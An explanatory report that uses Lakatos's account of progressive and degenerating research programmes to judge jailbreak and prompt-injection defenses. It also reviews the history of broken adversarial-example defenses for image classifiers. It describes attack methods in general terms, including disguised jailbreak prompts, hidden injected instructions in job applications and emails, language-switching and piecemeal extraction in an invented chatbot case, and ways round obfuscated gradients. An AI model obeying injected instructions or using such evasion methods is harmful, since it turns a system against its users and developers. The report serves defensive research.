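# Is Jailbreak Defense Research Progressive or Degenerating?

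## Jailbreaks, defenses and the attacks that break them

People can make machine learning models fail on purpose. An image classifier that recognises a stop sign may misread one with a few altered pixels, and a chatbot that refuses a plainly worded request may answer the same request when it is disguised. For more than a decade, researchers have proposed defenses against such attacks, and other researchers (sometimes the same ones) have broken them. The early work was on image classifiers, but most recent work is on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos offered a way to assess whether a line of research is adding to knowledge or only patching its latest failure, and this report applies it to research on jailbreak defenses.

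### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. For images the idea has an exact form. Take a model with parameters θ, an image x and its correct label y. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for a change δ that makes the loss as large as possible while moving no pixel by more than a small bound ε:

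maximize L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The bound is meant to keep the picture looking the same. A common choice is 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 255-step scale of pixel brightness (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*). The bound is a crude proxy, since a real attacker has no reason to respect it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) still defend it in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, arguing that the problem is at least well defined and that a model that fails under this restriction will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

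Tiny changes to an input can change a classifier's answer when they all push the result in the same direction. Suppose a classifier tells handwritten 3s from 7s by multiplying each of 784 pixels by a weight and adding up the results. A negative total means "3" and a positive one means "7". Each weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, and a particular 3 scores −5. Shifting every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction raises the total adds 0.0125 per pixel, or 9.8 in all. The score rises to 4.8, and the classifier labels the 3 a 7. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel, typically moving the total by only about 0.35.

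Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that, with n inputs and an average weight of size m, changing each input by at most ε can move the total by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs. When they tested this on a real linear classifier that distinguishes 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, on digits that people can still read. They thought that deep networks fail for the same reason, because they too behave almost linearly. That explanation is doubtful, because *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a direct test in which networks were unusually non-linear in exactly the directions that adversarial examples take. The arithmetic shows how small changes can add up, but it hasn't been established as the cause of these failures in deep networks.

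For a deep network the attacker cannot simply read off the weights, but can compute the gradient, which gives for each pixel the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues took one step of size ε in that direction. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, took many smaller steps, pulling the image back inside the bound whenever it strayed. They also put attack and defense into a single formula. The attacker chooses δ to maximize the loss; the defender chooses θ to minimize the average of that maximum over all images:

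minimize over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

If a defender could drive this quantity close to zero, no permitted change would fool the model, whatever method the attacker used. But researchers usually can't compute the inner maximum exactly, so an attack finds a bad input that may not be the worst one. When an attack fails, either the model is robust or the search was poor. Much of the trouble in this field comes from mistaking a poor search for a robust model.

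### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the subject, describes a jailbreak as a transformation. The attacker rewrites a request the model would refuse as a disguised prompt, and succeeds if a judge finds that the response fulfils the original request. The judge uses the original request because the disguised prompt may look little like it. The disguise can be a role-play, a string of apparent gibberish found by computer search, or a long conversation that gradually approaches the subject.

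A jailbreak resembles an adversarial example, but its definition has no limit ε on how much the input may change and no agreed loss. The image problem needs a limit because turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog is not an attack on a classifier. For jailbreaks, any input counts, because a harmful answer is harmful whatever the user typed. Whether an image is misclassified is a matter of fact, but "harmful", as Rando and colleagues point out, has no formal definition, and researchers commonly use another language model to judge it.

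In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone other than the user, and hides instructions in material that the model reads to make it act against the user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications, one of which contains invisible text telling the model to approve it. An injection can do more harm when the model can take actions. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a running series of posts, imagines an assistant that summarises a user's email and reads a message ordering it to delete the inbox.

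David C's title compares prompt injection with an old database flaw that let text typed into a web form run as a command. Programmers largely fixed that flaw by sending commands and data through separate channels. A language model receives both in one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so David C suspects that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections by whose intent the attacker defeats. A jailbreak defeats the model designer's intent and typically produces dangerous content, while a prompt injection defeats the user's intent and typically leaks a file or sends an email the user never meant to send. Not everyone uses the terms this way. Simon Willison, who coined "prompt injection", complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that many people use it for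 jailbreaks too. In another post, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, he makes the same complaint about a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, which had filed jailbreaking under direct prompt injection. The taxonomy's 2025 edition, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues and also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*, has separate chapters for "direct prompting attacks" and "indirect prompt injection".

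### Four families of defense

A defense is a method meant to stop such attacks by changing the model or the system around it. A deployed system's safeguards are all the defenses running on it. Nasr and colleagues sort the language-model defenses they examined into four families.

The easiest defense is to add instructions to the prompt. A developer can tell the model what to ignore, mark off the text it should trust, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted material. A more elaborate version uses automated search to find protective wording that works against a collection of known attacks. These defenses all depend on the model giving more weight to the developer's words than to the attacker's, even though both arrive as text in the same prompt.

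Developers can also train a model on attacks. They generate examples of jailbreaks or injections and adjust the model's parameters until it handles them correctly, hoping that it will also handle attacks it wasn't trained on. In earlier research on image models, Mądry and colleagues generated new attacks against the current model throughout training. This is much more demanding than training on a fixed set of attacks, but Nasr and colleagues argue that it is the only form of training on attacks that has produced meaningful robustness.

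Separate filters leave the model unchanged. A second, usually smaller model checks the input, the output or both, and blocks whatever it classifies as unsafe. One filter can protect many models. But the filter is itself a trained classifier, so it is vulnerable to adversarial inputs, and making it stricter blocks more harmless requests.

The last family of defenses relies on a secret that the attacker is assumed not to know. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret key and asks it to repeat the key while ignoring the text under inspection. If the detector doesn't repeat the key, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. MELON runs an agent twice, replacing the user's request with a secret, harmless dummy task the second time. An action that appears in both runs cannot have come from the user's request, so it probably came from an injection.

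Xu and colleagues instead group defenses by the stage at which they act, with a separate class for methods that intervene while the model is generating its response. Other protections don't rely on the model at all, such as ordinary code that limits which tools an agent can use or checks its output for a known password. David C recommends designs of this sort, and *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an output check of this kind was the only defense the attacks in its tests did not break.

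### What it means to say that a defense works

No defense stops every attack. An attacker who can rewrite a model's parameters can make it do anything, so that attacker's success shouldn't count against a filter. Researchers therefore begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, can do and wants. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defense because a scientific claim must be one that some experiment could contradict. Without a threat model, the claim "this model is robust" is either refuted at once by an unrealistically powerful attacker or impossible to refute, because its author can dismiss each successful attack as out of scope. Attackers must also stay within the threat model. If a defense promises to withstand pixel changes up to a certain size, an attack that uses a larger change may be informative but does not break the defense.

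The main distinction in what attackers know is between white-box access, where they have the model's parameters and can compute gradients, and black-box access, where they can only send inputs and observe the outputs. Some black-box systems return only text, while others also return the probabilities behind each word, which helps an attacker a great deal.

Whatever access an attacker has, security researchers assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from nineteenth-century cryptography, under which only the key has to stay secret. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep something secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. A freshly drawn random key may meet these conditions, but a defense that works only while nobody has read the paper about it does not.

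The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of forbidden requests, on which an attack works. The choice between attempts and requests matters because a low rate per attempt can still give a persistent attacker a high chance of success. If an attack works on 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 500 times has a better than 99% chance of getting through at least once. Willison's remark that in security 99% "is a failing grade" is about attackers who can keep trying. A model that refuses every request has a success rate of zero but is useless, so the rate should be reported with some measure of how useful the model remains.

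The rate depends most on which attacks the testers used. A static evaluation uses a fixed set of attacks collected beforehand. It is easy to run and repeat, but it can make a defense look effective when the attacks would have failed without it. In the tests for *AutoDojo* (2026), a set of static prompt injections succeeded only 0.3% of the time against a recent model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with no defense in place, so any defense added to that model would have scored well.

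An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defense under test. The attacker studies the defense, tries an input, sees how the system responds, and revises the input, perhaps thousands of times. Gradients can guide the revisions, as they do for images, but for text it often works better to have another language model propose and improve the inputs, or to recruit people. Nasr and colleagues, for example, ran a contest with more than 500 participants. Attacks that aren't tailored to the defense can fail even when the model is still vulnerable. Some early image defenses scrambled the gradients that standard attacks follow, so those attacks failed, but the adversarial examples still existed and an attacker who understood the defense could find them another way.

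Even if a good adaptive attack fails to break a defense, that doesn't show that no attack can. Some researchers now acknowledge this in print. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a defense against prompt injection, reports testing an adaptive attack that, for most configurations, never got a signal it could use to improve. The paper doesn't count this in the defense's favour and claims robustness only to static attacks. That is honest, but it leaves open whether the defense can withstand adaptive attacks, which is what its users would most want to know.

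### One turn of the cycle

Research on jailbreak defenses has largely repeated one sequence. A team gathers known attacks, designs a defense, tests it on those attacks or similar ones, and reports an attack success rate near zero. Other researchers work out what the defense depends on and design an attack to exploit it. The success rate then climbs, and it passed 90% for most of the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested. Defenders respond by adding the new attack to the training data or training the filter to recognise it, and the reported rate drops back towards zero.

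*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defender has fully specified the defense. By this definition, a repaired defense is a new defense, and the attack that broke the old version is only a static test. Passing that test is little evidence that the repaired defense will withstand the next attacker. Adaptive tests by the defenders themselves do not settle the matter either. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports breaking thirteen defenses whose designers had attempted such tests. Rando and colleagues observe that companies often patch commercial models against a newly published attack without announcing it, so outsiders cannot tell what changed.

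After a round of attack and defense, one known attack may no longer work, which has some value to whoever runs the system. It is less clear that each round adds knowledge, such as a better understanding of why the model failed or the ability to predict which of the next ten proposed defenses will survive.

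## Lakatos's test for progress, restated for defenses

Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) was a Hungarian-born philosopher who worked in Karl Popper's department at the London School of Economics. Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would prove it wrong, and that scientists should reject it once they make such an observation. Lakatos objected that good scientists often keep a theory despite such observations. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way Newton's theory could not explain, but they kept the theory until Einstein had a better one. Lakatos thought they were right, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains.

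Attackers have broken so many jailbreak defenses that Popper's rule of abandoning an idea after one failure would also eliminate nearly every approach here, including any that is making slow progress. Yet researchers who can always explain a failure away will never learn from one. Lakatos wanted a standard that lets researchers keep an idea through some failures, provided they put those failures to good use.

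### Hard core and protective belt

Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, judged research programmes instead of single theories. A research programme is a series of theories that share a hard core, the claims that the programme's researchers refuse to give up. In Newton's programme, the hard core is the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. An astronomer can't work out where to look for Mars from these laws alone, and has to add the masses and positions of the planets, the bending of light in the atmosphere and an account of how the telescope works. Lakatos called such additions the protective belt.

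When a prediction fails, the logic runs as follows:

If (hard core and protective belt), then observation O.
Not O.
Therefore, not (hard core and protective belt).

Something inside the brackets is false, but logic alone can't identify which part. Each programme has a rule, its negative heuristic, that the fault must lie in the belt. It also has a positive heuristic, a partly worked-out plan for developing the belt. Newton began with a single point-like planet circling a fixed, point-like sun. He knew this was wrong, because by his own third law the planet must also pull on the sun. He then let both move around their common centre of gravity, added more planets, gave the bodies size, and finally let them spin and pull on one another. In Lakatos's telling, he started to look anxiously at the facts only at that stage. A plan like this sets the order of work, so researchers don't have to wait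 for the next failure to find out what to do.

Lakatos used to tell his students about an invented planet that strays slightly from the path Newton's laws predict. A Newtonian blames a smaller, unseen planet, works out where it must be and asks for a bigger telescope. If the telescope shows nothing, the Newtonian suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the planet, and sends a satellite to look for the cloud. If the satellite finds no cloud, the Newtonian suggests that its instruments may rest on a mistaken theory. Each explanation commits the Newtonian to something that nobody has seen and that can be checked, even if together they look like a string of excuses. If the satellite finds the cloud, Lakatos counts that as a great victory for the programme.

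### Progress and degeneration

Lakatos called a research programme progressive if it met two conditions, and degenerating otherwise. It is theoretically progressive if each new theory in the series predicts something its predecessor did not, and empirically progressive if some of these predictions turn out to be true. He required new predictions at every step but only occasional confirmation, since a good idea may need years of work before a test confirms it.

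One of Lakatos's main examples of a confirmed prediction was Halley's comet. In LSE's transcript of his 1973 BBC radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, he recalls that when Newton published his theory, most people took comets for warnings from God, while Kepler had thought that they travel in straight lines. Newton's theory implied that some comets follow ellipses and therefore return. Edmond Halley calculated when one of them would return, and it did, after he and Newton had died. Lakatos says that Halley predicted the time to the minute. Halley actually predicted little more than the year, but no rival theory could have predicted even that.

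Lakatos's example of degeneration was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that workers would become poorer in absolute terms, that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialised country, and that socialist states would have no conflicts of interest with one another. When these predictions failed, Marxists offered explanations that Lakatos said were "all cooked up after the event". For example, they used a theory of imperialism to explain why workers' living standards had risen. One could dispute his choice of predictions, but his complaint was that the repairs never led Marxists to a successful new one. He did not object to failed predictions alone, since Newton's programme also had plenty of them.

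A programme can therefore progress even though tests refute every theory in it. William Prout proposed in 1815 that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, is an exception. Prout's followers blamed impure samples and spent decades improving purification, but chlorine still came out at 35.5. Early in the twentieth century, Ernest Rutherford's school found that chemists had been wrong to assume that chemical methods can separate any two pure elements. Chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37, which behave identically in chemical reactions. Successive versions of Prout's theory had failed, but chemists had learned a great deal by defending it.

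According to the LSE transcript, Lakatos thought scientists could honestly stay with a degenerating programme and try to turn it round, as long as the record of its failures stayed public. Paul Feyerabend objected that a verdict nobody has to act on is hardly a rule, and Thomas Kuhn and Larry Laudan also objected to parts of Lakatos's account. But Lakatos had good reason to be lenient. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's help, judged that researchers who explained group differences in IQ scores by environment were working in a degenerating programme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Urbach's paper something of an own goal, because in 1987 James Flynn published large rises in scores from one generation to the next, which heredity could not explain.

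Scientists often call a suspicious repair "ad hoc", and Lakatos used the term for three separate faults. Some changes predict nothing new. Lakatos's example was Galileo's idea that objects on Earth naturally move in circles, which ruled out nothing that earlier theories had allowed. Other changes make new predictions that all fail, as happened to a 1924 theory of light and atoms by Niels Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater. Still others predict correctly but have no connection with the programme's main idea. His example was Max Planck's 1900 radiation formula, which fitted the measurements before Planck had a theory behind it. Planck found one within months, and quantum theory grew out of it, so even an ad hoc change can be worth having. For defenses, "ad hoc repair" here means a change that removes a known failure and predicts nothing further.

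### What makes a prediction novel

The simplest meaning of "novel" is new in time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) reports that philosophers once called a theory's consequence a prediction if nobody had verified it when the theory was built, and an accommodation if somebody had. Lakatos at first also required that neither the programme's earlier theories, nor its rivals, nor common opinion would have led anyone to expect the fact.

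His colleague Elie Zahar noticed that under Lakatos's definition, Einstein deserved no credit for explaining Mercury's orbit with general relativity, because astronomers already knew about the orbit. Yet physicists took the explanation as strong evidence for the theory. Zahar proposed that a known fact can still be novel if no rival predicts it and the programme's hard core wasn't devised to explain it. Einstein had designed his theory to solve other problems, so Mercury's orbit counted as novel. Lakatos accepted the change in a paper he wrote with Zahar.

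John Worrall has since developed the idea. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, he argues that it matters whether the theorist used the evidence to build the theory, not which came first.

These differences affect how we judge defenses. Suppose a team publishes a filter in March. An attack invented in June is new in time. An attack from the previous year is not, but if the team never used it to train or adjust the filter, Zahar and Worrall would still count the filter's success against it as good evidence. Machine learning researchers rely on the same idea when they hold back part of their data for testing.

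However, outsiders can't see which attacks a team used in building its defense. Someone who has read about an attack may design the defense to stop it without adding the attack to the training data. Publication dates are easier to check, so an attack invented after the defense came out is the safest test, even if Worrall is right that timing doesn't matter in itself.

Lakatos's comparison with common opinion also helps judge whether a forecast about a defense is novel. Anyone who has followed this field expects a new defense to fall to an adaptive attack, so forecasting only that it will fall is not novel, but forecasting that it will fall to one kind of attack and withstand another would be novel.

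### Changing the problem and shrinking the claim

Lakatos judged programmes differently if they made no predictions about observations. His example was Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a logic that would show how strongly facts support a scientific theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap ran into sub-problems, solved some of them and found more. The work looked busy and successful, but it ended in technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn.

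A problem-shift is the replacement of one problem by another. Lakatos called it degenerating when the new problem is less interesting than the old one. In the worst case, researchers solve only problems that their own earlier attempts created. He did not object to all problem-shifts, since researchers who miss their original target but solve something more important have done well. The test's obvious weakness is that somebody has to decide which problem matters more.

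Researchers can also keep the problem and change the meaning of the words in it. Lakatos examined this in *Proofs and Refutations* (1963–64), a dialogue about mathematics. Leonhard Euler conjectured that V − E + F = 2 for every solid with flat faces, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube, for example, gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A student in the dialogue offers a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. One way to save the conjecture is to rule that a hollow cube isn't a real polyhedron, a move Lakatos called "monster-barring". Repeating it often enough leaves only the empty theorem that the formula holds for every solid for which it holds.

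A better response is to ask which step of the proof the hollow cube breaks. The proof in the dialogue, by Augustin-Louis Cauchy, removes one face and stretches the rest flat like a rubber sheet. This is impossible for the hollow cube, because its inner surface stays closed. A picture frame can't be stretched flat either. The proof relied on the unstated assumption that every solid with one face removed will stretch flat. Lakatos called such an assumption a hidden lemma.

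Once mathematicians know why Euler's formula fails for some solids, they can look for a rule that covers those solids too. Under the wider rule, the number of vertices minus edges plus faces equals 2 for each separate surface, minus 2 for each tunnel, plus 1 for each ring-shaped face. This gives 4 for the hollow cube and 0 for a picture frame with mitred corners. It also gives 2 for a cube with a square hole drilled through it, which obeys Euler's formula although a ban on solids with holes would have excluded it.

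Defenders face the same choice after a successful attack. They can declare the attack outside their threat model, even though the published model did not exclude it, or they can look for an unstated assumption that the defense relied on. If the attack succeeded while every listed assumption held, the list is incomplete. The early image defenses that scrambled gradients, for example, relied on the unstated assumption that attackers need gradients.

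### Four programmes in defense research

Lakatos's terms need some translation to apply to machine learning defenses. A theory corresponds to a defense together with a claim about which attackers it stops and why. A successful attack within the threat model refutes the claim. A programme is a series of such defenses whose designers keep the same core belief each time a defense fails.

The four programmes below are reconstructions, inferred from what defenders keep and what they change, and no defender has endorsed them. Allan (2016), in *Imre Lakatos*, warns that hard cores are difficult to reconstruct and that Lakatos thought it possible only with hindsight. Allan also warns that without clear rules a historian can choose whatever material suits them. The rule here is that a belief belongs in the hard core if a defender would have to drop it before moving to a different kind of defense.

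Researchers in robust training believe that a model is vulnerable because of what it has learned, and that the right training will make it resist attacks it wasn't trained on. When a trained model fails, they blame weak or overly similar training attacks, the size of the model, or the amount of data. Their positive heuristic is to train as Mądry and colleagues did, with a stronger search for attacks each time. Because the hard core is about unseen attacks, it can yield novel predictions. For example, a team might train a model only on gibberish found by computer search and predict how well it will resist human role-play. If each new model resists only attacks similar to those in its training set, the programme is degenerating, even if reported attack success rates are low. Defenses that add protective wording to the prompt fit this programme loosely, since they also rely on the model to determine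 which instructions to follow.

Filter research has a different hard core, the belief that attacks or their results have some recognisable mark that a separate classifier can learn to spot through any disguise. After a failure, designers change the classifier, its training examples, its threshold or the place where they apply it. The programme's best predictions come from tying the filter to something every successful attack needs, because designers can then predict that many untried attacks will fail. They have much less reason to expect this if they only add recent attacks to the training examples. Detectors built on a secret key, such as Data Sentinel, share this hard core but look for a different mark.

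Certification starts from the belief that defenders can prove robustness rather than rely on tests. Take the linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s. Changing every pixel by at most ε can move its score by at most 784 × 0.05 × ε (pixels times weight times change), or 39.2ε. A 3 that scores −5 is therefore still classified as a 3 under every change smaller than 5/39.2, or about 0.127 per pixel, so no attack within that limit can succeed. The calculation is much harder for deep networks, and researchers usually have to settle for cautious bounds. The protective belt contains the proof methods, the kinds of network, and the size and type of change that the proof covers.

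An attack cannot refute a correct proof, so confirmed predictions are a poor measure of progress in certification. Lakatos's criticism of Carnap provides a better test. Certification progresses if its proofs come to cover the changes that real attackers make, and degenerates if researchers keep proving results about small pixel changes mainly because those are the changes they can handle. Jailbreaks are hard to fit to this test because they have no agreed ε. A proof that covers the addition of up to twenty words to a request, for example, does not cover any other way of disguising it.

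People who try to limit harm by system design hold, as their hard core, that some attacks will always succeed against the model, so the system around it should restrict the damage a compromised model can do. They can change their minds about which tools an agent may use, which actions need a person's approval and where ordinary code should check the output. They assume that the attacker already controls the model, list what the attacker could then do, and remove as many of those options as possible. This leads to the unusual prediction that, if the design is sound, the rate of serious harm should stay about the same when testers swap in a more vulnerable model or use an attack nobody had thought of when the system went live. The programme is less useful against jailbreaks, because the harm is often the text itself and there is no tool to remove.

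Robust training and system design are rivals in Lakatos's sense because they rest on conflicting views about whether anyone can ever rely on the model, although a company can use both. The boundaries between programmes are debatable. Someone could treat all four as a single programme whose hard core is that chatbots can be safe enough to sell. A move from training to filters would then be an ordinary change in the protective belt and would no longer count against training.

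### A checklist for repairs

For a single repair, Lakatos's test comes down to three questions:

1. Did the repair predict a success or failure that nobody had tried, or at least one that its designers had not used?
2. Did a test confirm the prediction?
3. Did the claim shrink to fit the last attack?

Readers can look for new predictions as soon as a paper comes out, but confirming them requires a test and may take years. To see whether the claim shrank, readers can compare the threat model before and after the attack. A narrower claim can be legitimate, since designers who discover that their defense works only against attackers without access to the model's parameters should say so. Narrowing the claim is a dodge when the only reason for the new limit is that it excludes the attack that worked.

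Predicted failures count as much as predicted successes, because designers who can say in advance how their defense will break understand something about it. The prediction also has to follow from the reason for the repair. Otherwise, as Lakatos saw, scientists could attach an unrelated guess to a failing theory and call the result progress. For example, a team might add to its list of banned words and also guess correctly that next year's models will be harder to fool, but the correct guess would teach the team nothing about its list.

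Strictly speaking, Lakatos wanted a new prediction at every step. But engineers protecting a live system can't always wait for one, and Lakatos did allow scientists to set a problem aside temporarily while the main work went on. One ad hoc repair therefore matters much less than a series of them.

### An invented example

Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot about a forthcoming detective novel. The chatbot has the whole text, and the publisher wants it to discuss everything except who the murderer is. A filter blocks any request that contains one of 200 phrases. The designers collect 100 attempts to get the murderer's name, find that the filter stops 98 of them, and announce that readers cannot get the name from the chatbot. Then readers start asking in Portuguese, and 70 of 100 attempts succeed.

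The quick repair is to translate the 200 phrases into Portuguese. Successful attempts in that language fall from 70 in 100 to 3, and the designers now say that the filter protects the ending against requests in English and Portuguese. This repair is ad hoc because it yields no new prediction to confirm, such as one about Spanish or role-play, and it narrows the claim to the two languages the designers have dealt with. When readers switch to Spanish, the designers will translate the list again. After ten such rounds, they will have 2,200 phrases and a filter that stops nearly every reported attack, but they still won't be able to predict what will happen in the next language.

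Another designer looks for the assumption behind the filter, which was that anyone who wants the name must use certain words to ask for it. The Portuguese requests showed that this assumption was wrong. Every successful attempt does, however, need an answer that reveals the murderer. The designer therefore replaces the phrase list with a second model, which is given the ending, checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks any that reveals the name.

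Before testing the new filter, the designer writes down two predictions. Requests in Finnish and requests framed as role-play, neither of which the designer used in developing the filter, should succeed fewer than 5 times in 100. Readers who piece the name together from many answers, each harmless alone, should usually succeed, because the filter checks each answer separately.

Testers then try all of these. Finnish requests succeed 4 times in 100, role-play 3 times, and the piecemeal method 60 times. The piecemeal method still gets the secret ending out, so it refutes this defense too. The repair is still progressive by Lakatos's standard, because the designer predicted this pattern of results from an explanation of the earlier failure, and the phrase list gave nobody a reason to expect it. The predicted weakness also suggests what to build next, a filter that reads the whole conversation.

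If 50 of 100 Finnish requests had succeeded, the repair would have been theoretically but not empirically progressive. The designer would then have had to find out why those requests succeeded, perhaps by checking whether the second model performs poorly in Finnish.

The output filter might also cut successful Portuguese requests to 3 in 100, as the translated list did. If a paper reported only that figure, readers could not tell the two repairs apart.

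## The case for degeneration: a decade of broken defenses for image classifiers

The case that defense research is degenerating can start with image classifiers, which researchers have been defending the longest. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later tests showed to be ineffective. Most of them date from before 2021, but the people now testing language models learned their methods from this history.

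Most of the evidence comes from three re-evaluations, published in 2017, 2018 and 2020, in which researchers attacked other people's defenses. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, worked on all three, so the evidence comes from a small circle of attackers, though they released their code so that others could check their work. The re-evaluations mostly report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack.

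### Ten detectors

By 2017 most attempts to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly had failed, and several teams tried to detect and reject such examples instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors from seven papers on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures of ten kinds of object). Each detector faced up to three attackers. The first did not know the detector existed, the second knew everything about it, and the third knew how the defenders had trained it but had to develop attacks on its own copy.

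Even against the first attacker, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the designers had. One detector caught 99% of simple attacks, but against the stronger attack it caught 81% and also rejected 28% of ordinary images. Against the attacker who knew everything, five detectors gave no protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

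One defense added an eleventh class, "adversarial", to a classifier of the ten digits. It caught 98.5% of attacks by someone unaware of it. An attacker who knew about the defense searched for changes that would make the model choose a wrong digit instead of the eleventh class. This worked every time, and the changes needed were only about 10% larger than for an undefended model.

Another team had noticed that adversarial digits differ statistically from real ones. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in MNIST but which the usual attacks change slightly. An attacker can leave the border unchanged. The difference also did not appear on CIFAR-10, so the detector had relied on a quirk of MNIST. Carlini and Wagner concluded that no property was yet known to distinguish adversarial examples from ordinary images. This conclusion counts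 directly against the hard core of filter research.

One detector did better. It ran the network many times with random parts switched off and rejected an image if the answers varied. The first attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of attempts. A redesigned attack succeeded 98% of the time, but on CIFAR-10 it needed changes about five times as large, though still invisible to people. Carlini and Wagner called randomness the most promising direction for future work. Other researchers hoped combining detectors would work better, but *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that combinations of weak defenses were not much harder to beat than the individual defenses.

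### Why a hidden gradient looks like robustness

The next re-evaluation found that many defenses shared a flaw. The earlier classifier of 3s and 7s, with its 784 pixels and weights of 0.05 or −0.05, can illustrate this flaw. Suppose a defender tries to remove small malicious changes by rounding every pixel to the nearest tenth before classification.

An attacker's gradient measures the effect of a vanishingly small change to the image. Rounding removes such changes, so the gradient is zero for all 784 pixels. The attack has no direction to follow and leaves the image unchanged. This happens on every test image, so the defender reports nearly perfect robust accuracy.

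A second attacker knows about the rounding and ignores it when computing the gradient, then shifts every pixel by 0.2 in the direction that raises the total. Each rounded pixel also moves by exactly 0.2, so the total rises by 784 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 7.84. A 3 that scored −5 now scores 2.84, and the classifier labels it a 7. Rounding had only made the adversarial example harder to find.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* gives this flaw its name and describes three forms of it, with a way round each:

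- Shattered gradients come from rounding, other abrupt steps or numerical errors. The attacker runs the real defense forwards but uses a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient, as in the example.
- Stochastic gradients come from defenses that do something random, such as resizing each image by a different amount. A gradient computed for one random draw may mislead on the next, so the attacker averages over many draws.
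- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defenses that pass the image through a long chain of computation. A gradient is a product with one factor per step, and fifty factors of one half leave less than a million-billionth of the signal. The attacker avoids the chain by searching only among images that it would leave unchanged.

The diagnosis also gives people warning signs to look for before they know how to break a defense. An attacker with the model's parameters can do everything an attacker without them can do, so black-box attacks should not work better than white-box ones. Attacks that take many small steps should beat those that take one large step, and random guessing should not find adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. Allowing larger changes to the image should raise the attack's success rate, and allowing unlimited changes should raise it to 100%. If a defense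 fails one of these checks, the attack on it was probably too weak.

### Nine defenses from one conference

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner applied the diagnosis to defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. They examined all nine accepted papers that claimed white-box robustness without proving it, so they could not have picked only easy targets.

Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. The attackers broke six of these completely and one partially, while staying within each paper's own threat model. Four of the underlying methods fell to 0% robust accuracy, and two others fell to 5% and 9%. The seventh, tested on handwritten digits, kept 55%. One team had resized and padded each image at random, and had called an attack that considered many of these random choices at once "computationally impossible". The attackers averaged over the random choices and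 cut the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Two of the six completely broken defenses were randomised, so the approach that Carlini and Wagner had thought most promising in 2017 did badly within a year.

Defenders can fairly reply that a field that only patched one defense at a time would not have produced a single explanation covering seven unrelated designs. The explanation also fit the two defenses that held up, the adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues and a close relative of it. Neither had obfuscated gradients, and the attackers could not reduce the robustness of either below what its designers had claimed. Still, the attackers made the diagnosis and built the attacks in the same study, so the seven failures were not quite a test of a prediction made beforehand, which came two years later.

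### Thirteen more, after the warning

According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defense paper tried an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The team picked thirteen defenses accepted at leading conferences, choosing one for each distinct idea, and reported the results for all of them. They bypassed every defense without new techniques, and called the problem "methodological rather than technical". All the designers accepted that the attacks worked, except for one group that did not reply.

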